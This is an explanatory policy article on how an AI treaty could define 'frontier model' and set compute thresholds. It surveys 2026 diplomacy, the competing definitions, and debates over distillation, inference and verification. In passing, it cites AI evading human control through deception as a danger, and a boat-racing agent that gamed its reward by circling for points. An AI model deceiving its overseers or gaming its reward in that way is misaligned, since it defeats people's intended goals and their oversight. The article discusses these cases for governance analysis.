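# Defining "frontier model" and setting compute thresholds in an AI treaty: who writes the operational terms

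## Treaty definitions and the state of international AI talks

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have states accept limits on the most powerful AI systems, or let other states monitor how companies build them. It would need to define the systems it covers. These are usually called "frontier models", which roughly means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The usual way to make the term precise is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists. Governments have signed appeals, opened a dialogue and voted on a United Nations draft, but they have left the definition for later.

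### What a definition does in a treaty

Suppose two states sign a one-sentence treaty that requires each to declare every frontier model its companies train. A company in the first state then finishes a new model, and the government doesn't declare it. When the second state objects, the first replies that the model is an ordinary commercial product, weaker than the best on the market, and therefore not a frontier model. Both governments may be honest, but the treaty can't settle the dispute because it doesn't define "frontier model".

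A treaty could define a frontier model as any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Companies near that threshold would then know whether the duty applies to them, governments would know what to declare, and an undeclared model above the threshold would be a violation regardless of anyone's opinion of its quality. States could still dispute the facts, such as whether a company's records are true, but they would have much less room to dispute what "frontier model" means. This makes the definition operational, meaning that two parties can apply it to the same case and get the same answer. A developer just below the threshold would have no duty, so every government with a promising AI company has a reason to care where the drafters set it.

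A treaty needs more of this precision than a political declaration does. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it, and one party can hold another to its wording. A declaration records what leaders want or intend. It isn't legally binding, so its drafters can use vague terms, which make signatures easier to collect. General Assembly resolutions are mostly closer to declarations than to treaties. The Assembly adopted its first two on AI in March and July 2024, both by consensus, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the Associated Press, called both non-binding.

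A domestic law binds people and companies within one jurisdiction, and the legislature that wrote it can amend it without the agreement of other countries. The European Union, whose regulations work like domestic law in its member states, has already set a compute threshold of 10^25 operations in law, and some US states have set one of 10^26.

### Basic terms

Those figures count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast hardware performs operations rather than the total number performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, while 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 58 days.

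An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's output fits the training data. A training run is this process from start to finish, usually on thousands of chips at once. Training compute is the total number of operations in the run, counted under a stated rule because engineers can count the same run in more than one way.

Post-training is further training of an already trained model. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Post-training can happen months after the original run and at a different company, so a treaty has to settle whether the extra computation counts toward its compute threshold.

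A threshold is the value at which a duty or ban begins to apply. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as success at breaking into a secured computer network, and it can be applied only after someone has chosen the test, the passing score and who will run the test.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A group of heads of government asked for capability thresholds in September 2026. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the joint appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent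 evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

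The phrase about thresholds is worded like a treaty trigger, in which states must meet once a model reaches some level. The text does not define "frontier AI models", list capabilities, or include a test, score or compute figure, and it does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed the line. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) made much the same observation at the time, adding that the Call is not binding and that governments would have to negotiate the details. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and used its language on thresholds.

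Press counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish presidency's list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland supplied two of the names (its president and its prime minister), and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total, listing "Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries". A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another state may have joined overnight, since the Call remains open for endorsement, or someone may have counted Finland twice.

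The absent countries matter more than the signatories, because a compute threshold mainly affects countries where companies train the largest models. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, among those that had not signed, along with Britain, France, Japan and India.

France then sponsored its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which President Emmanuel Macron's office published on 9 November. The next day, the Dutch government posted the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which has the same opening sentence and which it classes as a diplomatic statement. Its opening describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and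 promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed, and that the EU and the US government could act today by enforcing European legislation and anti-hacking laws already in force. He is probably right about the timing, because the September Call only asks states to explore an institution. But EU and US enforcement would do little about a model that a developer trains and uses elsewhere, and that gap is the reason for wanting a treaty.

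### The United Nations

The UN already has two bodies for AI. A General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, set out how both would work. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes as a place for policy discussion and consensus-building. Neither body's described role includes drafting binding rules.

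The two leading AI powers disagree on whether the UN should go further. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the US representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said certain major powers were taking the opposing position to try to preserve their technological superiority.

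In November, Russia introduced a 13-point draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirms a central role for the UN in discussions of AI, opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise the technology, and calls for wider access for developing countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) noted that it excludes military uses.

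The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57 in every account, but reports differ on the abstentions and the date. Russian outlets, relying on Russia's deputy UN envoy, give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure seems more likely because it makes 183 participating states, close to the 184 and 183 in two other votes that EconoTimes reported from the same batch of resolutions, while the lower figure makes 178. However, the same article also gives 47 abstentions for a vote on trade, so the number may have been copied by mistake. Russia's UN mission put the vote on 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and EconoTimes put it on 25 November, the date of the press release.

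EconoTimes reported objections about process and the UN's role. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway, which had co-launched the September Call, voted against the draft. China, which had not signed the Call, voted in favour, as did India and Brazil. So a government can want an international institution with thresholds and still vote against a UN text on AI, or vote for the text without wanting such an institution. Any serious negotiation over definitions would need states from both groups.

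The draft still has to pass the full Assembly, which was due to take it up in December. No report of a plenary vote had appeared by 4 December. Approval would produce another resolution but would not by itself start a treaty negotiation.

### The United States and China

The United States and China are also talking directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a bilateral communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. This is a smaller version of the problem of defining "frontier model", because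 without an agreed meaning of "incident", each government decides for itself when it must notify the other.

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. According to the White House, the United States and China agreed to use it. Trump had told the General Assembly that all US government documents would adopt the term, and he wrote after the summit that Xi "seemed to like" it, as ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reported. After the leaders' next meeting, however, Rediff (2026) quoted an account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke of risks "associated with AI". A Sputnik headline of 12 October attributed concern about the renaming to a Russian deputy foreign minister.

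The new name could affect what an agreement covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than humans at almost everything, which is a much narrower class than AI. If one version of an agreement covered "SI" and another covered "AI", a party could later claim that its duties applied only to systems beyond human level. A clause stating what the term covers would prevent this. Berkowitz's account of the fact sheet includes the new name but no such clause.

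Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails.

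According to the summary at the top of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders did not discuss a specific definition of superintelligence. This looks like a misreading of the same interview. In the body of the article, Trump's remark about definitions concerns the word "minimum". HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, also reports that when asked what a minimum basis meant, Trump answered that they had not gone into definitions. The remark is therefore no evidence about whether they discussed what superintelligence is. The corrected version is hardly better for treaty drafters, since the leaders agreed on a minimum and left its content open.

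On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Major" and "involved" would both need definitions before either state could accuse the other of a breach. The separate talks on autonomous weapons have faced a similar difficulty. Trump also said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

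### Compute thresholds in official texts

No compute threshold is part of any treaty in force or any formal treaty negotiation under way in early December 2026. The September Call has none, and press accounts of the White House fact sheet, the Shenzhen meeting and the Russian draft mention none. The Paris texts are political statements, so they could not bind a state to a threshold.

The official texts that set a compute threshold are domestic laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, says several treaty proposals appeared because many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Some published treaty drafts include exact compute figures, but these are proposals that bind no state.

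## What "frontier model" means

People use "frontier model" in three senses. The relative sense covers the most capable models at a given time. The absolute sense covers any model able to cause large-scale harm, whatever other models can do. The listed sense covers models that an authority has named. Suppose a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, and two years after its release a dozen better models are on sale. It is no longer frontier in the relative sense, but it still is in the absolute sense because its abilities haven't changed. In the listed sense, it is frontier only if the authority currently lists it.

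### Where the phrase came from

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. It gave an influential early definition of "frontier" in absolute terms, applying the word to any foundation model that was highly capable and could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert make chemical or biological weapons or evading human control through deception.

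They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they proposed would begin before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They believed that no model then in use was this dangerous. To find models that might be, they suggested looking at those that advanced the state of the art, and at first simply at those trained with a very large amount of computation. Their absolute definition therefore needed a relative test in practice, and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation.

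Four months later, governments defined the frontier mostly in relative terms. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union attended the summit that produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration places the frontier at general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning systems built for one field, such as biology, that could cause harm. The British government's definition for the summit, which Out-Law News quoted, covers only general-purpose models.

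The word "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration would be ambiguous in a treaty. It could refer to the day of signature, which would fix the standard at the best model of November 2023, and many later models would meet it. It could also refer to the day someone applies the text, in which case the standard would rise whenever a company produced a better model. The states at Bletchley didn't have to choose between these readings, because the Declaration imposed no legal duties.

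At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The commitments' definition, given in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), is also relative. It covers general-purpose "models or systems" and omits the word "today's" and the clause on narrow AI.

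Later definitions mostly keep the relative sense but draw the boundary in different places. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, defines them as "the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time" and names seven as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in April. Sexton does mention that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their latest models from the public because of the models' hacking ability. His list therefore seems to count only models on general release, a condition that isn't in his definition.

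The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly at Chinese institutions, defines the term more broadly. It includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, agents (which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and robots built on frontier models. It sets no fixed compute threshold, and its boundary shifts with a system's tools and permissions. The definition binds no government, but a Chinese delegation that started from it would want to cover many things that Sexton's list leaves out.

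### How each sense would work in a treaty

A treaty with a relative definition of "frontier model" needs a rule for how far a model can fall behind before the treaty's duties stop applying to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes a rule from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, under which a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". Suppose Model A is released in January as the world's best model, and Model B, slightly weaker, is released in June. B is frontier because A hasn't been out for a year. The following January, A joins the comparison group, and B stops being frontier because it doesn't outperform A, although B itself hasn't changed.

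The same wording would fail if a treaty froze development. After a year without progress, only the best model would outperform all the others, and a new model that matched it would be exempt from every duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this problem with a definition that covers models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), so a new model that matched the best one would also be frontier.

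A relative definition has the advantage of keeping the number of regulated developers small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time for this reason, since only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. The drawback is that dangerous models become exempt as the threshold rises. That could be acceptable if defences had improved in the meantime, but a relative definition exempts the models even if defences haven't improved.

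Defining "frontier model" also requires someone to measure where the frontier is. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can. He has a point, because there isn't even an agreed basis for comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses two tests for different purposes. Under one, a model is frontier if it scores above every earlier release on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Under the other, it only has to beat its own company's earlier models, so a model from a developer far behind the leaders could qualify. Anthropic calculated its own index score for Claude Mythos from a different selection of benchmarks and warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with the public ones. Two governments relying on such figures could therefore classify the same model differently, even if neither made a mistake.

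An absolute definition keeps a dangerous model under the treaty however old it gets, but the number of developers it covers can grow. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computation each year and more companies can afford it. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, because companies train larger ones. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26. The projection for 2030 is 239 models above 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues expected that if millions of people could one day create such models, governments might have to regulate use instead of development.

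David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, made a political version of this objection after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory audits and risk assessments. Sacks said that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules do not work for "the long tail of small custom models" in businesses. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts this with safety advocates' long-standing worry that people can download small models and customise them until few guardrails remain. Both points can be true, in which case a treaty with an absolute definition would need either duties light enough for small developers or a harm threshold high enough to exclude most of them.

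Somebody must also decide what counts as large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that an expert regulator could maintain and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, but they worried that the regulator would keep expanding it. The worry would be stronger between states, since each expansion might burden one country's companies but not another's.

A list of named models removes most doubt about who has duties, if the parties trust whoever keeps it. EU law gives the European Commission the power to keep such a list, and companies in the EU must accept its decisions. No body has similar authority over both the United States and China. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from any country before release, with start-ups and academic systems exempt. He expected companies to welcome the "frontier" designation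 as prestigious. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that he hadn't explained how a US-based body would compel Chinese developers to take part. In a treaty, the designation would also bring inspections and perhaps bans, which would make it much less prestigious.

### What a legal definition can be built from

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, by the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, examines the elements a definition could include. It mainly covers American law, but the same elements are available to treaty drafters.

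Technical inputs to training include the amount of computation, the size of the dataset and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). Developers can measure these inputs and estimate them before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply. But training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As methods improve, a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold. A company may also design its model to stay below the threshold, an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Any fixed cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary because most risks vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes.

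A definition based on capability avoids the first of these proxies, so it goes out of date more slowly. However, good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to build, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A rule that depends on a test result can therefore control a model's release but has difficulty controlling its training.

Drafters could also define frontier models directly by risk, which would let them exempt a capable model that had proved harmless. The Institute considers this the best-targeted approach in theory, but considers risk even harder to measure than capability. Two rival states would probably find it harder still, since a government can always say that its own companies' safeguards are adequate.

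A definition of "frontier model" can also include what the Institute calls an epistemic element, which separates models that regulators understand from unfamiliar ones that might have unknown abilities. American chemicals law already works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance missing from it is legally "new". With a similar list for AI, models would leave the frontier category as regulators learned about them. Deciding when a regulator knows enough is difficult and requires either a proxy or an authority with a set procedure.

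An authority usually lists dangerous models, which leaves a new model free of duties until the authority acts. If it lists familiar models instead, a new model has duties until the authority clears it. This second arrangement suits a treaty better if the parties fear secret development, but it gives the authority more power to delay a rival's products.

A definition can also depend on what a developer should know. An early version of a California bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with enough computation that they "could reasonably be expected" to match a stated level of performance. Under such wording, a developer can't avoid being covered by choosing not to test its model. Courts are used to judging what a reasonable company would have expected, but governments accusing each other of breaching a treaty may have no court that both accept.

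Deployment context means who uses a model and how many users it has. EU law includes the number of users among the factors that can bring a model under its strictest rules. This number is useful where harm grows with use. The type of user also matters, since a model reserved for an army poses different risks from one open to the public. The Institute doubts that deployment context alone can define a frontier model, because it usually gives too little information about risk.

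The choice also depends on what other governments can check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, but they thought AI safety was too poorly understood for that. They instead analysed limits on pre-training compute, the computation used in a model's main initial training run. They warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training and the running of finished models.

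### Four hard cases

Small changes of wording can reverse several of these verdicts.

| Case | Relative | Absolute | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Only if it scores close to the best | Yes, if it keeps the dangerous ability | Only once named |
| Specialised biology model | No, if the text says "general-purpose" | Yes, if dangerous, unless the text excludes narrow models | Only once named |
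| Old model improved by new tools | Possibly, if the text covers systems | Yes, once the combination is dangerous | Status unchanged until the authority acts |
| Unreleased internal model | Yes, if it beats or matches the best | Yes, if dangerous | Only if the authority learns of it |

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less computation. If the small model scores well below the leading models, a relative definition excludes it, even if it has kept the one ability that made the large model dangerous. An absolute definition works better here. A compute threshold could also miss the model if the drafters counted only the computation used in the small model's own training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports related ways of reaching frontier capability below a threshold, including reusing parts of existing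 models and using more computation when the model answers.

A specialised biology model might be the best in the world at designing viruses but able to do little else. Most relative definitions exclude such a model because they require general ability, although the Bletchley wording and the World Internet Conference's could include it. The absolute definition by Anderljung and colleagues also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the ground that the harm would be intended or foreseeable and that more targeted laws should deal with it. As an example of the danger, they cited an experiment in which a narrow drug-discovery system, asked for toxic molecules, produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A treaty that copied their definition would need a separate clause to cover specialised biology models.

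An old model with new tools is a hard case because the model itself doesn't change. Developers connect models to software that lets the models control a computer, and Sexton notes that these agent platforms fall outside rules written for models. If an absolute definition counted tools, a developer could suddenly acquire treaty duties because someone else wrote a better tool for a model it released years earlier. If the developer had published the model for download, it couldn't take the model back. Drafters could place the duty on whoever combines the model with the tool, but the treaty might then cover thousands of small firms.

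A treaty that covered only deployed models would miss unreleased ones, which are the most pressing case. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. If a relative definition compares models with the best in existence rather than the best released, one company's secret model could also push a competitor's public model out of the category without the competitor or its government knowing.

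An authority can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and nobody can test a model before it exists. The duty to declare a model can therefore cover an internal model during training only if it depends on something the developer knows in advance. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a regulatory definition to work this way, and suggested basing it on the data, algorithms and computation a developer plans to use.

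## Why compute is used as the measure, and the alternatives

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on the computation a developer plans to use, rather than the data or algorithms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

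The argument for using compute as the measure has four premises: more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, a more capable model brings more risk, developers can estimate the compute before a training run begins, and outsiders can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends all four. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, whose policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay.

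### Compute and capability

A language model in training predicts the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. Lower loss usually comes with better performance on real tasks, though some abilities seem to appear in jumps. Compute is therefore tied to risk only indirectly, through loss and then capability. Because each of these links is imperfect, Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute, still call it a "very crude proxy" for risk.

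Hooker disputes the link between compute and capability because small models keep outperforming larger ones. Falcon 180B (180 billion parameters) did worse than Llama-3 8B (8 billion). On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years because of better data and training methods. These comparisons weaken the case for compute less than they seem to, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and a small model can train on far more data than a large one. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, so it can't avoid a threshold without giving up capability. That is true at any one time, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*,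 the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason.

Distillation is one way to use less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind policy writers, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger "teacher" model with 3% of the compute. A rule could count the teacher's compute too, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends, following the European Commission. This works when one company trains both models, because it knows how much compute each used. It works less well when a company trains its model on answers from a foreign competitor's model, because it has no records of how the competitor trained the teacher. A rule could also add a second test, such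 as benchmarks. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, observes that EU law can use them to classify a model whose compute is below the threshold.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. That advice now looks dated because training has changed. OpenAI later trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It scored 77% on a difficult science test, while GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks was probably its starting point, scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question, but the case still shows a problem with counting all operations equally. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for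 reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training compute.

Inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to deal with because it adds nothing to training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference should therefore perform like one trained with about 600 times as many operations, or 10^26.8. Heim and Koessler had suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. Ord's example would need a factor of about 600, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 to less than 2 × 10^23 and cover many more models.

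Ord noted in early 2025 that many inference techniques stopped helping beyond a certain limit, although developers were raising that limit quickly. Using 10,000 times the normal computation is also too expensive for everyday work, but a state or criminal group planning an attack might need it for only a few problems.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of a model's performance. Ord thinks including inference in a legal threshold would cause serious problems, since the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another. For a treaty, his objection seems decisive, because a government can declare a model once but can't declare every use of it. As a possible fix, he suggests covering every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, plus any model above about 10^24 whose post-training lets it benefit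 from heavy inference. Inspectors would then have to judge what the post-training did, and he admits that the line would be less clear.

### Capability and risk

Two models with the same training compute can pose different risks. Hooker gives the example of one model that has had safety training and another that hasn't. Heim and Koessler add that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. These differences matter little if the threshold is used only to select models for examination, because the examiners can look at the safety training afterwards.

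Small models with narrow dangerous skills are a bigger problem, because they fall below any threshold designed for general-purpose models. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, included a separate threshold of 10^23 operations to cover models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, one such model exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler are also unsure that compute thresholds make sense in biology. Specialised tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to matter would cover many laboratories. Data quality also affects the capabilities of these tools much more than those of general models. The two sides mostly agree here, and a treaty concerned with engineered viruses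 should control these tools by some measure other than compute.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues more broadly that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. This is a good reason not to base all AI law on compute, and Heim and Koessler agree that most rules shouldn't depend on it. They would apply rules against hiring discrimination, for example, to the use of a system whatever its size. A treaty about large-scale harm could leave such matters to domestic law.

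### Estimating and checking compute

Developers already estimate the compute of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing hardware for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Hooker objects that the laws of the time didn't say exactly what to count, for instance when one developer continues training another's model. Better drafting can fix much of this. Heim and Koessler think the details of the counting method aren't critical, since the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a duty to report, where a counting error might lead to an unnecessary report. Under a ban, the same error could make a lawful run unlawful, and a rival government would have strong reason to dispute the count.

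Outsiders can check compute because it leaves traces in hardware. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Hooker accepts that the number of operations is the same on any hardware and that cloud companies could infer it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the link to hardware could let governments align rules for models with rules for computing infrastructure. A treaty between rivals depends heavily on being able to check compute from outside, since neither side will want to hand over its best model for testing.

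Compute use is harder to check between states than within one. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so there is no independent cloud company to ask about their usage. Hooker warns that tracing a training run may be infeasible if it is spread across many owners' machines. Ord notes that inference is easier to spread across sites than training, so governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss more of it.

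### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main answer to the objections is that a compute threshold should only be an initial filter. It selects the few models worth examining, and tests and risk assessments then determine what precautions the developer must take. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger mostly light duties, such as notifying the government, and more demanding duties should depend on better evidence. EU law partly follows this pattern. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model doesn't.

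Later writers largely accept this role. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Epoch AI lists what compute misses but still thinks compute can help identify models that deserve scrutiny. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, considers compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Even Hooker would keep some kind of threshold, though hers would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

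The filter argument answers the objection that compute catches harmless models well, because testing can clear them, but it does little to answer the objection that compute misses dangerous ones, because nobody tests models below the threshold. Distillation and heavy inference both lead to dangerous models being missed, so a treaty would need another way to cover them, such as benchmarks or a power to designate specific models.

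The argument also doesn't justify a treaty that bans all training above some amount of compute. Under such a ban, the threshold alone determines what is prohibited, whereas Heim and Koessler want developers to be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Supporters of a ban have to argue that nobody can yet test reliably for the dangers they fear, so a rule both sides can check is worth adopting even though it will sometimes be wrong. They may be right, but Heim and Koessler don't argue this.

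### Governance misspecification

A measure that works when states sign a treaty may later stop serving the treaty's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the term "governance misspecification" to any legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to use as a goal than its place in the race. The system learned to drive in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses without finishing the race.

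An imperfect proxy can still make a good rule. A 55 mph speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely. A proxy is misspecified when it no longer serves the rule's purpose.

The Soviet Union once got around an arms control treaty through the definition of a term. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. On the accepted reading, an object was in orbit only after it had completed one, so the missile complied with the treaty while allowing the kind of surprise attack from space that the ban was meant to prevent. In 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to wording that covered such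 missiles.

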